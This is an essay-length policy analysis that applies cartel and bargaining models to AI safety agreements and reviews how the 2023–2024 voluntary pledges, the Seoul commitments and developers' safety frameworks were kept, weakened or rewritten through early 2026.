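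Some people expect recursive self-improvement to give one AI developer a permanent lead. Anyone who believes this has much less reason to keep a promise of restraint, whether or not the belief is true. But many of the same people also think an unrestrained race could end in disaster for everyone, including the winner. That lowers d, because a breach then puts the cheater at risk too. Whether a developer's fear of losing outweighs its fear of catastrophe depends on the beliefs of a few executives, which outsiders can't easily observe.

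The agreement may also change d, s and δ over time, so all three could be quasi-parameters in Greif and Laitin's sense.

### Booms and false alarms

In the example, the parties do not anticipate the jump in temptation. Rotemberg and Saloner (1986), in *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Price Wars during Booms*, asked what a sensible cartel would do if it foresaw such a jump. They first set out the model in a 1984 working paper, *A Supergame-Theoretic Model of Business Cycles and Price Wars During Booms*.

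In the simplest version, N identical firms all charge the monopoly price and split the market evenly. A firm that slightly undercuts the others takes all the customers and earns about N times its usual share of that period's profit. The others then punish it by charging no more than cost forever, which wipes out its future profits. Every firm can see how strong demand is at the start of each period, but demand in one period doesn't help predict demand in the next. A boom therefore raises the reward for cheating but leaves the punishment unchanged.

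With δ at 0.9 and steady demand, up to ten firms could sustain the monopoly price. If demand doubled for one period, and such booms were rare enough not to affect expected profits much, only five could.

The cartel can still hold at that point. Rotemberg and Saloner's firms respond to a boom by lowering their tacitly agreed price until undercutting it is no longer worth the punishment. Nobody cheats, and nobody is punished. The "price wars" of the title are shifts to a less ambitious agreement. But if the firms can choose only between the full monopoly price and open competition, they stop cooperating when demand is high, and they earn less in many periods than a cartel that can adjust.

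For AI, this suggests that an agreement with adjustable terms might survive a boom by getting weaker, while an all-or-nothing promise would fail outright. A pause commitment is close to all-or-nothing. A competitor clause allows a partial retreat, so it could in principle preserve an agreement that would otherwise end. But the retreat would come when models were improving fastest, so the agreement would fail the survival test during those periods even if everyone complied.

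Rotemberg and Saloner argued that price wars tend to break out when demand is high, though many economists had thought they mostly break out in recessions. They conceded that one could build a model that supported the older view, and rested their case on evidence. Price wars among American railroads in the 1880s and car makers in the 1950s came when demand was high. Cement was a standard example of cartels breaking up in recessions, yet Rotemberg and Saloner found that cement prices tended to fall when the economy was doing well.

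Their theory is weaker where firms can't expand quickly. If a firm's costs rise steeply with output, it can't serve the whole market, so it gains less by undercutting its rivals. At an unchanged price, a boom can even make cheating less attractive. Similarly, an AI developer already short of computing power might be unable to serve the customers it could win by breaking an agreement. AI progress also has not looked like a series of unrelated booms. If capability and revenue keep growing, a jump today is also a sign of further growth, which makes the case more like a lasting rise in both d and s.

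*Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information* (Green and Porter, 1984) studies a cartel whose members, unlike Rotemberg and Saloner's firms, see only the market price and not each other's output. The price may be low because a rival has secretly sold more or because demand happens to be weak. If the firms ignored low prices, everyone would cheat, so they start a price war of limited length whenever the price falls below a certain level. In equilibrium nobody cheats, but weak demand still causes price wars.

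Suppose, in the running example, that every real breach is detected, but a compliant party appears to have cheated in one period out of ten, and any alarm ends the agreement for good. Future benefits are then less certain even for an honest party, so the loss from a breach falls from 9 to about 4.3, which is too little to deter a temptation of 6. A shorter punishment would reduce the harm from each false alarm, but it would also deter real cheating less.

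Missed breaches can also make the agreement fail. With no false alarms but only a 50% chance of catching a breach, the expected loss is 4.5 and the agreement doesn't hold. It can hold only if the chance of detection is at least two-thirds.

Rotemberg and Saloner's model predicts that cartels have trouble in booms, while Green and Porter's predicts trouble in slumps, but the two models fit different parts of an AI agreement. Everyone can see a public release, so limits on releases resemble the Rotemberg and Saloner case. Limits on training are closer to Green and Porter's. METR could judge from inside Anthropic whether extra compute explained the speed-up there. But if a treaty capped training compute and a developer's models suddenly improved, a rival without that kind of access might reasonably suspect a secret training run and stop complying, even if nobody had broken the cap.

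### When one side is getting weaker

Both cartel models assume that the members stay about equally strong, but wars often involve a rising power and a declining one. Fighting destroys things both sides value, so some peaceful division should leave each better off than a war would. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, argued that such a bargain nearly always exists and that only two mechanisms can explain why rational leaders miss it. Either they have private information and reasons to misrepresent it, or they face a commitment problem.

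Fearon used the 1904 war between Russia and Japan to illustrate private information. Russian leaders were almost certain they would win and saw no need to make concessions. Japan's chief of staff put the chances at about even, provided that Japan attacked at once. Japan had much better intelligence about Russian forces and knew how far its own army had improved. If the Russians had known what the Japanese knew, they might have offered more. But they would have had no reason to believe Japan if it had told them how good its army was, since a weak Japan would have said the same thing.

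Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, doubted that private information explains enough about war. Fighters in a long civil war usually learn a good deal about each other in the first few years, yet many such wars continue. In the 1930s Britain was unsure what Hitler wanted, but it became more willing to fight as it found out. By the last days before the war, the Foreign Secretary, Lord Halifax, could see no way to accommodate a German demand for land in the east. A better estimate of an opponent's strength or aims can show that no deal is acceptable. Better measurements of AI capability could do the same. They would help parties that disagree about the facts, but not parties that agree on them and expect one side to take advantage later.

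*Commitment Problems and Preventive War*, from Political Violence at a Glance, explains that a rising state can't credibly promise restraint even if it wants to, so the declining state may attack while it still can.

A small example shows when this happens. Two sides have to divide a pie worth 1 today and another worth 1 tomorrow. Today the declining side could force the issue, which would win it 80% of both pies at a cost of 0.3:

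0.8 × 2 − 0.3 = 1.3

If the declining side waits, the rising side can offer it at most everything there is to divide today. Tomorrow the declining side will get only the share its reduced power can secure.

If that share falls to 0.2, waiting is worth at most 1 + 0.2 = 1.2, so the declining side fights now. If it falls only to 0.4, waiting can be worth up to 1.4, and a peaceful bargain is possible. In the first case, both sides would still prefer a deal that gave the declining side 1.4 in total to a fight. But the rising side would have to give up 0.4 tomorrow, when it would need to give only 0.2.

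Powell showed that the same rule covers a wide range of conflicts. Bargaining breaks down if power shifts between one period and the next by more than the surplus from agreement, which is what remains after each side receives what it could secure on its own. In the example, the surplus is the 0.3 that conflict would waste, and forcing the issue today would leave the rising side with 0.4. If the declining side's share falls to 0.2, the rising side can secure 0.8 tomorrow, a gain of 0.4, which exceeds the surplus. If the share falls only to 0.4, the gain is 0.2, which is less than the surplus. A higher cost of conflict also makes agreement easier to sustain. At a cost of 0.5, forcing the issue would be worth only 1.1 to the declining side, so it would accept even the larger fall.

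Powell's rule covers war and any other way a party can "force the issue" by using its current power to lock in a share of future benefits, even though doing so shrinks the total. He points to earlier work on coups and on politicians who expect to lose office and so build their policies into the bureaucracy. These politicians accept a clumsier policy because their successors would otherwise undo it.

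Powell also considers bargaining over things that are themselves a source of power, such as the Golan Heights in 1967. A state might refuse any concession for fear that each one will make the next demand harder to resist. Fearon showed that this fear is not enough to cause a war if power shifts smoothly, because the rising side can keep each demand small enough that the other side would rather concede than fight. A sudden shift can cause a war, and Powell calculates how large it must be. If war would destroy a fraction f of what the sides are dividing, the rising side's chance of winning has to jump by at least f/(1 − f). For example, if war would destroy a fifth, the jump has to be at least 25 percentage points.

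This is probably the closest analogy to AI releases. Each model a regulator allows onto the market earns money for the next one, so repeated approvals can make the developer steadily harder to regulate. If models improve gradually, the regulator may never find a release worth opposing. But if a model would suddenly give its developer far more power, the regulator would have reason to act before its release.

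### Once the mine is built

Power can also shift because one side has made an investment it can't take back. The economist Raymond Vernon described this in *Sovereignty at Bay* (1971), a book about multinational companies and the countries where they invest. Eden, Lenway and Schuler (2004) summarise the argument and later evidence on it in *From the Obsolescing Bargain to the Political Bargaining Model*.

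A mining company that is still choosing between countries can ask for low taxes and other favours. Once it has dug the mine, it can't take the mine elsewhere, and the government can raise taxes or even seize the property. By then, local firms may have learned enough to run the mine. Vernon called this the obsolescing bargain because the original terms become obsolete as power shifts to the host government. It is a commitment problem in which the company is the declining side. A company that foresees the problem will ask for better terms at the start or invest less.

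The theory seemed to explain the many nationalisations of mines and oilfields in the early 1970s, but it explained other cases much less well. Eden and colleagues report that companies kept their bargaining power in most of the case studies. Chile nationalised two American copper companies in 1971. Kennecott, which had built alliances in Chile and abroad, recovered nearly the full value of its investment, while Anaconda, which had no domestic allies, got nothing. Oil companies in Canada defeated a national energy programme in the 1980s by enlisting the American government, moving their rigs abroad and cancelling new investments.

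Manufacturers kept their bargaining power more easily than mining companies did, especially in high-technology industries, because governments had reason to stay on good terms with a company that could keep supplying new technology. In Mexico, the government's position was strongest when foreign car makers first wanted to enter the market. The car makers gained power after they had set up factories and formed ties with local suppliers and dealers, because their sunk investment had made the country and the companies dependent on each other.

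A frontier developer resembles both the copper mine and the car maker. Its data centres are expensive and hard to move, and they depend on local electricity and permits. But most of their value lies in what the developer will produce next, which it can withhold from a government that seizes the buildings. The car makers are the better comparison as long as new AI models keep arriving. If progress stalled, a government would lose less by imposing harsher terms on a developer, and Vernon's prediction would become more plausible.

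### The price of being inspected

So far, inspection seems to be the remedy for suspicion. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) asked why states don't use it more. The world spent about $2.7 trillion on armed forces in 2016, and rivals could often save money by agreeing to keep the same military balance with fewer weapons. The usual explanation for why they don't is fear of secret cheating, but a state could in principle let inspectors look wherever they liked.

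They argue that an arms deal must meet two requirements, which they call transparency and security. The transparency requirement is that monitoring must be good enough to make cheating unattractive. The security requirement is that monitoring must not reveal so much that the inspecting side would rather use what it has learned to attack or to build up its own arms. When the first requires more openness than the second allows, no deal is possible.

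A simplified version fits the running example, in which the chance of detection had to be at least two-thirds. Suppose inspectors also pick up military secrets, and the inspecting side could gain 12 times the chance of detection by exploiting them. At two-thirds, it would gain 8, less than the 9 it would lose by ending the agreement, so the deal works. The deal keeps working until the chance of detection exceeds three-quarters. If the secrets are more valuable and the multiple is 15, the gain at two-thirds is 10, and no level of inspection satisfies both sides.

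Coe and Vaynman's most striking case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein feared the United States, which was openly trying to overthrow him, would use the inspections to help do so. American intelligence agencies took the lack of evidence as a sign that Iraq was skilfully hiding the programmes, as it had done before. The United States invaded in 2003. The suspicion had some basis, because Iraq had also planned to restart the programmes when sanctions ended.

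They also offer a reason why the naval treaties of the 1920s limited ships while the same powers failed to agree on armies and air forces. Spies could reliably observe battleship construction, so nobody had to admit inspectors. Limits on land and air forces would have required inspections, which Britain resisted because they might have exposed its weaknesses. The cruisers that secretly exceeded weight limits in the 1930s suggest that spying was less reliable for checking weight, presumably because ships are easier to count than to weigh.

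Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor on its own. Coe and Vaynman estimate that the arms races in their cases account for almost 40% of all military spending in the last two centuries. That makes their trade-off important, but doesn't show that it caused all of the spending.

Some limits are much harder to monitor than others. Coe and Vaynman contrast a ban on making the nuclear material for a bomb with a ban on turning that material into a weapon. The material is made slowly, in a few large plants. Building the weapon is quick and easy to disguise, and inspectors might have to search many military bases to find the work. Civilian uses also make monitoring harder, so Coe and Vaynman expect cyber weapons to be much harder to limit than warships.

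AI has a similar split. A large data centre is visible and uses a lot of power, so inspectors could probably check a cap on computing hardware without learning much about a developer's methods. To check a limit on automated research, they would have to know what the models were doing and how well it worked, which is roughly what a competitor would want to know. Anthropic gave much the same reason for its redactions to METR's report.

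An independent assessor such as METR helps because it doesn't sell models and can keep a secret. It can see more than a rival would be allowed to and publish only its conclusions. But everyone else then has to trust both the assessor and whoever decides what it may publish. The inspectors in Iraq worked for an international body, but that didn't reassure Saddam Hussein.

Coe and Vaynman find that if inspections revealed no secrets, a deal would be possible however quickly a cheater could arm and however slowly the other side could respond. With perfect monitoring, the other side would learn of a breach at once and be no worse off than if there had never been a deal. In AI policy, the response window is the time a party has to act between discovering a breach and the breach becoming decisive. On this argument, a short response window doesn't rule out an agreement, because the window would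 be just as short without one.

The argument depends on the complying side being equally ready to respond in both cases. A developer that had paused for a year might have lost researchers or given up its contracts for computing power. It could keep both on standby, but that would use up some of the savings from the agreement. Powell gives an extreme example. In 1953 President Eisenhower worried that the cost of being permanently ready to deter the Soviet Union might drive the United States to war or to some form of dictatorship.

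### Who is the declining side in AI?

Applying the commitment problem to a regulator and a developer requires deciding which of them is losing power. Either answer is defensible, but the two lead to very different predictions.

Suppose the regulator is the side losing power. Models can improve a great deal while a legislature debates a bill, and developers see their best models months before anyone else does. As businesses and public agencies come to rely on those models, taking them away gets harder, just as Mexico found it harder to confront car makers that employed its workers and bought from its suppliers. A regulator in this position should act early, even on thin evidence and at some economic cost, because a developer's promise to cooperate later isn't credible. The developer could reassure the regulator by giving up power in a way that is hard to reverse. Amodei's proposal for mandatory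 testing, with a government power to block releases, would partly do this. METR's access to Anthropic would not, because it depends on company policy.

Now suppose the developer is losing power relative to the government. In 2023 governments had little AI law and few staff who could test a model, but they have since gained more of both. A serious accident could quickly turn the public against the industry. The developer's money is increasingly tied up in data centres, and the government has police, courts and control over the electricity supply. The developer would then want to secure favourable rules while it still had influence, for example through a weak federal law that blocks stricter state laws, like the clause on employers' health plans that Hacker described. It might also hurry to release products, since a product that millions of people already use is harder to ban.

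The regulator seems to be in the weaker long-term position while models are improving quickly, mainly because its need for the next model protects the developer, as new technology protected manufacturers. This judgement rests on analogy, since neither case includes a direct measure of bargaining power. The regulator's position could also improve quickly, because a legislature can recover much of its power in a single vote, unlike a declining state facing a stronger army.

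The same issue arises between developers. A company that expects to lose a narrow lead within months could try to lock in its advantage by releasing a model early, or it could propose a common limit while it still has something to offer. Powell's rule suggests that the choice depends on how much the company and its rival would save by avoiding a race and how quickly the lead is disappearing.

The original theory applies more directly between governments. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war* argues that both of Fearon's mechanisms, especially the commitment problem, create a significant risk of pre-emptive war before one state develops artificial superintelligence. No higher authority can enforce a promise between great powers, and superintelligence could shift the balance of power greatly and quickly.

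However, Powell's formula gives some reason for doubt. If war would destroy half of what the two sides are competing for, the rising side's chance of winning would have to jump by 100 percentage points before a patient state preferred to fight. A nuclear war could easily be that destructive. Sabotage and cyberattacks destroy far less, so under the formula they are a more likely response than an invasion, provided they don't escalate.

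### Where the assumptions fail

The models leave out legal enforcement. Cartels and rival states have no one to enforce their agreements, but a government can write a developer's promise into law and fine the developer for breaking it. In the running example, a temporary doubling of d raised the temptation to 12 against a loss of 9, so a fine of more than 3 would be enough to keep the agreement if it were sure to be imposed. This works only if the regulator can detect the breach and is willing to impose the fine, and fines that look large today may look small to a company whose revenue has multiplied.

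The models also assume that the parties know what is at stake. Powell deliberately leaves out private information, and the cartel members know their own profits exactly. Nobody knows the value of s for an AI safety agreement, because it depends on the chance of disasters that have never happened. Developers and evaluators sometimes disagree even about whether a model has crossed a threshold, as the dispute over Anthropic's research speed shows. Two parties could both want to comply and still disagree widely about how much a breach would harm them.

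Each side also contains people with different aims. Powell includes a version of his model in which a country has two rival factions, and the one in power starts a war because victory would help it stay there, even though the country as a whole would be better off at peace. This version resembles the struggle within the Japanese navy before 1936 more closely than his main model does. With AI, an administration may oppose limits that most legislators want, and a chief executive who favours a pause may face shareholders and staff who don't. Evidence that an agreement benefits "the company" or "the government" therefore isn't enough to predict that it will last.

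Gains are also hard to lock in. The declining side in the two-period example could secure 80% of tomorrow's pie by acting today. A regulator that forces through a strict law can't be sure of keeping what it wins, because the next legislature may repeal the law. This uncertainty makes early confrontation less attractive and leaves more room for a bargain. Releasing open-weight models is an important exception, because no later agreement can recall the copies.

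The cartel comparison is weakest on who benefits from restraint. Cartel members keep the profits from theirs, and their customers pay higher prices. When AI developers restrain themselves, most of the benefit goes to people outside the agreement, who avoid some risk of a cyberattack or a pandemic. A developer counts only its own share of that benefit in s, so an agreement may fail even if its value to the world is far greater than the temptation to break it.

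## The first AI safety pledges and how far they were kept, 2023 to 2024

In July 2023, four months after OpenAI released GPT-4, seven companies (Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) made eight voluntary commitments to the White House. They promised to attack their own models to find dangerous abilities, a practice called red-teaming, with help from outside experts. They also promised to share information about risks with governments and one another, protect the weights (the trained parameters) of unreleased models from theft, and reward outsiders who reported flaws. The remaining commitments were to label AI-generated audio and images, publish what each new model could and could not do, prioritise research on social harms, and develop AI to help with problems such as cancer and climate change.

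The government gave little in return. The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) presents the commitments as only a first step towards binding obligations and does not promise the signatories lenient treatment later. The companies presumably hoped to look responsible and to influence the laws that followed. They probably had to change little, since PYMNTS's *Apple Signs Biden Administration's Commitment for AI Safety* reports that observers noted at the time that many AI companies already followed many of the practices. Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, welcomed the pledges in CNAS's *Noteworthy* (2023) but thought they had to lead to binding regulation.

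Where a commitment mentioned particular models, it covered only those more powerful overall than the "current industry frontier", with GPT-4 and Claude 2 among the examples of that frontier. This exempted every model already on the market. Which later models it covered depends on what "current" means. If it means July 2023, the clause covers more models each year, as ordinary products overtake GPT-4. If it means the time of each new release, the clause covers only models more powerful than any before them, and a company in second place is exempt however capable its model is. The named examples suggest the first reading, but the text is ambiguous.

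Eight more companies joined in September 2023, including Nvidia, IBM and Cohere, and Apple became the sixteenth signatory in July 2024. The text for the September group, in the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments* (2023), covers only models more powerful than the signatory's own best. That makes sense for companies behind the frontier, whose models might otherwise never have been covered. But it leaves out a new model that matches the company's best at a lower price, even though the lower price can give many more people access to the same abilities. The September text also added qualifiers, such as requiring testers to give significant attention to biological or cyber risks only "where relevant to the model's capabilities and use case".

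Neither version required a company to hold back a model. A developer could find a dangerous ability, report it and release the model anyway without breaking any of the eight commitments.

### Promises about abilities that did not exist yet

Anthropic tried to fill that gap in September 2023 with its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first safety framework built on if-then commitments. Anthropic (2026) later explained that it wanted the policy to deal with risks that didn't yet exist but could emerge rapidly. Language models were then essentially chat interfaces, so safeguards strict enough for the models of 2026 would have been pointless, but lighter ones that suited the models of 2023 would soon have been too weak. Anthropic therefore tied its safeguards to what a model could do.

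For biological weapons, for example, Anthropic would test whether a model could provide enough biological knowledge to help someone create one. A model below that threshold needed only basic safeguards, called AI Safety Level 2 (ASL-2), while a model above it needed ASL-3 safeguards, which gave stronger protection against misuse and theft of the weights. To prevent misuse, Anthropic eventually built classifiers that screen users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous content. Anthropic had committed to pausing both training and deployment if the required safeguards weren't ready.

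Anthropic defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and higher levels largely undefined, because it couldn't yet tell what safeguards such models would need. This was an honest way to handle uncertainty, but it also meant that Anthropic would write the most demanding rules later, when it had more money at stake.

The cartel models suggest another difficulty with if-then commitments. In Rotemberg and Saloner's model, firms preserve their agreement during a boom by asking less of each other when the temptation to cheat is greatest. An if-then commitment instead becomes stricter when the temptation is greatest, because a model that crosses a threshold is probably also its developer's best product. The pause commitment was easy to make in September 2023 because it concerned models that nobody had built.

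The biological threshold did lead to action. Anthropic activated ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025. It never established whether its models had clearly crossed the threshold, but it treated the doubt as a reason to apply the safeguards. The models passed most of the quick tests, so Anthropic could no longer argue that the risk was low, though the tests weren't strong evidence that it was high. Anthropic also supported a long trial in a real laboratory, which gave ambiguous results, and such studies took so long that more powerful models were available by the time they finished. Anthropic reported that it could apply the safeguards at reasonable cost, and it credited the policy with pushing it to develop better classifiers.

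This is fairly good evidence that a company can keep an if-then commitment despite a vague threshold when the safeguard is not too burdensome, although it comes from the company's own account. It is much weaker evidence about the pause commitment. The safeguards were feasible, so Anthropic apparently never had to choose between a long delay and breaking its promise, and it dropped the pause commitment in February 2026, before it reached the higher levels.

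Anthropic had also hoped other companies would copy the policy, and it says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months.

### Bletchley and Seoul

In November 2023 the British government held the first global AI safety summit at Bletchley Park. The Bletchley Declaration, which 29 governments signed, called for a shared scientific understanding of AI risks, more transparency from frontier developers and better testing capacity in the public sector. Several governments and leading developers also agreed at the summit that governments should have a role in testing new models before and after release. This agreement was not legally binding, and each testing institute still had to negotiate access with each developer.

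Progress on access was slow, as far as public records show. Wang and colleagues looked for evidence that the 16 White House signatories had shared non-public information about risks with a government. By the end of 2024, they found it only for OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both signed memoranda letting the US AI Safety Institute test their models directly. Other companies may have had unpublished arrangements, so two is a minimum.

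The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, produced a stronger text. Sixteen companies, including Zhipu from China and G42 from the United Arab Emirates, signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. Under the text archived by AGORA as *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), each company agreed to publish a safety framework by the following summit, held in France in February 2025. The framework had to define thresholds at which a severe risk would be intolerable unless the company adequately reduced it. In the extreme, companies would "not develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below those thresholds.

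The Seoul commitments extended Anthropic's if-then design, including a form of pause commitment, to much of the industry, but they contained no competitor clause. They also repeated the White House practices almost item by item, an example of what Hacker, and Mahoney and Thelen, call layering.

The main weakness was that each company set its own thresholds. Companies were meant to seek input from governments "as appropriate", but Tech Monitor reported that the signatories agreed on no common, precise definition of the thresholds. A company that set its threshold very high might never have to act on it. The Montreal Protocol's parties, by contrast, negotiated one schedule and tightened it together. The Seoul signatories could also change their approaches as the science developed, if they announced the change and gave reasons. This rule is sensible for a young field, but it makes the procedure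 test very easy to pass.

Many Chinese developers stayed outside the Seoul agreement and made separate promises. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (Zhang, Kodama and colleagues, 2026) describes how 17 companies, including DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu, signed safety commitments in December 2024 under a state-backed industry alliance. They pledged to assess models before public release and to keep testing them afterwards. DeepSeek has reportedly tested its models for self-replication and hacking ability, but it hasn't published the results.

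### Who kept the White House commitments?

Wang and colleagues made the most thorough check of the White House pledges. They divided the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company had a programme to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 signatories on what the companies themselves had published by 31 December 2024. Two researchers separately scored each of the 480 pairings of company and indicator. They agreed on about 76%, and the whole team settled the rest by discussion. Much of the disagreement came from ambiguous wording in the commitments.

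On average, companies met 53% of the indicators. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, followed by Anthropic at 80% and Google at 77%. Apple, which had signed only five months before the cut-off, scored 13%. Scores varied even more between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score of the 16 companies |
|---|---|
| Labelling AI-generated content | 92% |
| Public reporting on models | 64% |
| Research on societal risks | 55% |
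| Information sharing | 53% |
| Red-teaming | 35% |
| Help with society's greatest challenges | 35% |
| Rewards for outside reports of flaws | 34% |
| Security of model weights | 23% |

The top score partly reflects the scoring method. Half of the companies didn't make audio or image models, so they met most of the labelling indicators without doing anything. The eight that did make them still averaged 84%.

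The lowest score, for the security of model weights, is uncertain for another reason. The paper's abstract gives 17%, while its detailed results give 23%. The difference comes from Palantir, which scores 100% in the detailed results but is listed elsewhere in the paper among the companies with zero. Either way, most signatories published nothing to show they were protecting their weights.

A company may score low on a commitment because it broke the promise, because it didn't disclose its work, or because the promise was vague. The most likely explanation differs between commitments. Secrecy could explain low scores on securing model weights, because a detailed account of the defences could help a thief. Some signatories also mostly don't develop models, so they have few weights to protect. Eight companies scored zero on rewards, but secrecy is a poor explanation for this because a reward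 scheme works only if outsiders know about it.

The best evidence of outright failure comes from public reporting, because the pledge was to publish. All 16 companies described what their models could do, but only five published safety evaluations of their leading models. A few of the other 11 could argue that the scope clause exempted them, but the 11 also included Microsoft, a large developer that had signed on the first day. This fits the idea of a self-enforcing agreement, since companies made the disclosure that helped them sell models and were much less reliable about the one that might put customers off.

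Vagueness mattered most for the research commitment, in which companies made general promises about "protecting children" and "advancing privacy". Meta earned the point for protecting children by working with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on its platforms keeps it from detecting some sexual exploitation of children. The scorers gave credit for any constructive step, even when a company's other conduct worked against the same goal, so the scores on such items may be too generous.

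The study can't show how much the pledges changed the companies' behavior, because it doesn't measure what they would have done otherwise. The first seven signatories scored 69% on average, and the September group scored 45%. Wang and colleagues suspect that the commitments already suited the early signatories' businesses better, which is consistent with the observation in 2023 that many of the practices were already in place. If so, even a high score may reflect what a company already did before it signed.

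### The missing frameworks

The main Seoul promise, to publish a safety framework, is easier to check. Four more companies joined the original 16 signatories, making 20. METR's list of these documents, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, included 12 frameworks in December 2025, ten months after the deadline, ten of them from the original 16. Six signatories had published none: Inflection, Mistral, the Technology Innovation Institute, Zhipu, 01.AI and Minimax. The other two were IBM, which had only summarised its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices.

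The missing frameworks are best described as breaches, since secrecy can't excuse a company from publishing a document it promised to publish. The commitments apply only to "frontier AI", meaning models that match or exceed the most advanced ones, so a company that had fallen well behind could claim that it had no models to cover. That defence may be fair for some of the smaller signatories, but it's odd for companies that signed as frontier developers less than a year before the deadline.

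The Midas Project (2025), a watchdog group, used a stricter count and reported just after the deadline that most of the original signatories had not met every component of the promise. Those that fell short included Meta and xAI, which both now appear on METR's list of companies with a framework.

A company can also publish a framework that commits it to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the published documents against 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The study's March 2026 version still covered 12 frameworks, the latest count available. The median score was 18%, and Anthropic had the highest at 34%. A new industry was likely to score low against such a demanding standard, so a more useful comparison is the 51% that a company would have scored by adopting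 its peers' best practice on every criterion.

Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would accept. Many relied on words such as "severe" without any measurable condition, and most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause. Several measured risk relative to their competitors, which could let the whole industry lower its standards together. Stelling and colleagues concluded that outsiders would struggle to determine whether a company had kept its commitments. The Seoul text had asked for thresholds whose breach could be assessed, so some companies that met the deadline probably did not meet its terms.

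Once companies had complied by publishing, the main problem was therefore vague wording. That vagueness may even have made compliance possible, by leaving the room for reinterpretation that Panke and Petersohn describe. Some companies later changed the text as well. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), a nonprofit's ranking of AI companies, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier pause commitments, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

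The index suggests that a published framework is only a rough guide to a company's safety practices. Mistral, which had no framework on METR's list, came last, but xAI also received a failing grade despite having one.

### An executive order and its repeal

The Biden administration had always described the voluntary commitments as temporary. The White House's *Fact Sheet* (2023) on the September signatories called them a bridge to government action and said an executive order was coming. President Biden signed it on 30 October 2023. Companies had already promised to test their models. Among other things, the order required developers to tell the government when they trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and to share their red-teaming results. It imposed these requirements under the Defense Production Act, a law from the Korean War.

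Federal agencies acted quickly on the executive order. By July 2024, they had reported completing every task due within 270 days, according to the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2024) announcing Apple's signature. But a president can revoke an executive order, and President Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office, when it had been in force for less than 15 months.

The repeal happened because a new president disagreed with the old one, and it had little to do with AI progress. The parties hadn't discovered that the reporting threshold was out of date, and no developer had broken the agreement to get ahead. The president needed no vote in Congress, so in Hacker's terms the veto against formal change was extremely weak. A statute would have been slower to pass but much harder to repeal, which is a serious argument for legislation even when the first draft will soon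 need updating.

Wang and colleagues note that the voluntary commitments survived the repeal of the binding order that built on them. They lasted mainly because nobody had much reason to oppose them. The order imposed duties that companies and politicians could object to, whereas a company could leave its old pledge in place and do less to fulfil it.

The 2023 pledges would end once "regulations covering substantially the same issues" took effect, but the text doesn't specify whose regulations count or who decides. California has since required large developers to publish and follow safety frameworks, which partly overlaps with the pledges but doesn't cover, for example, the promise to share information with competitors. Signatories could therefore reasonably disagree about whether the pledges are still in force.

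## Companies rewrite their safety frameworks, 2025 to February 2026

After President Trump revoked the executive order, the strictest limits on American developers were mostly ones they had written themselves. During 2025 their models approached the capability thresholds in those documents, and the developers had to start paying for safeguards that had been hypothetical in 2023. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed one of its main commitments and carried out the narrower version eight days later. In February 2026 it dropped its pause commitment.

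### What a developer may do when a rival is careless

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers three kinds of capability: biological and chemical, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model reaches the High threshold if it significantly increases an existing risk of severe harm, and the Critical threshold if it creates a new kind of threat. OpenAI defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and even while it develops a Critical one.

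OpenAI had not yet worked out which safeguards would be enough for a Critical model, so it promised to "halt further development" until it had specified them. This is a commitment to pause, but OpenAI itself would set the standard for resuming.

The framework also lets OpenAI adjust its requirements if another frontier developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risks have changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's. Fortune (2025) reported that the clause soon drew criticism.

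Google DeepMind's framework of February 2025 had a looser clause, which recommended some safeguards for the whole industry because they would do little good if only one company used them. Google DeepMind said its own adoption of them might depend on whether others adopted similar protocols. It also said it aimed to share information with governments if a model reached a critical level and posed a serious, unmitigated risk to public safety, but only where sharing would help the development of safe AI (Google DeepMind, 2025).

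Anthropic had the oldest of the three clauses and had since broadened it. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis for the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund found that the 2023 policy allowed Anthropic to loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as a clearly bad actor scaling up so recklessly that a global catastrophe was imminent. The second version, from October 2024, replaced this with a much less extreme condition.

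| Clause | Trigger | What the company may do | What it must do or disclose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | A rival passes, or is about to pass, a threshold without equivalent safeguards | Lower its required safeguards | Acknowledge the overall risk, including from its own models, and press the US government to regulate |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Other relevant organisations do not adopt similar protocols | Not adopt some of its own | Nothing specific to the clause |
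| OpenAI, April 2025 | A rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | Adjust its requirements | Confirm the change in risk, announce the adjustment, avoid a meaningful increase in overall risk and stay more protective than the rival |

Outsiders can check OpenAI's trigger most easily because releases are public, although they may disagree about whether the safeguards are comparable. Anthropic could have acted on a belief about a model that a rival had not yet released. That creates the problem Green and Porter described, in which a false alarm ends cooperation although nobody has cheated.

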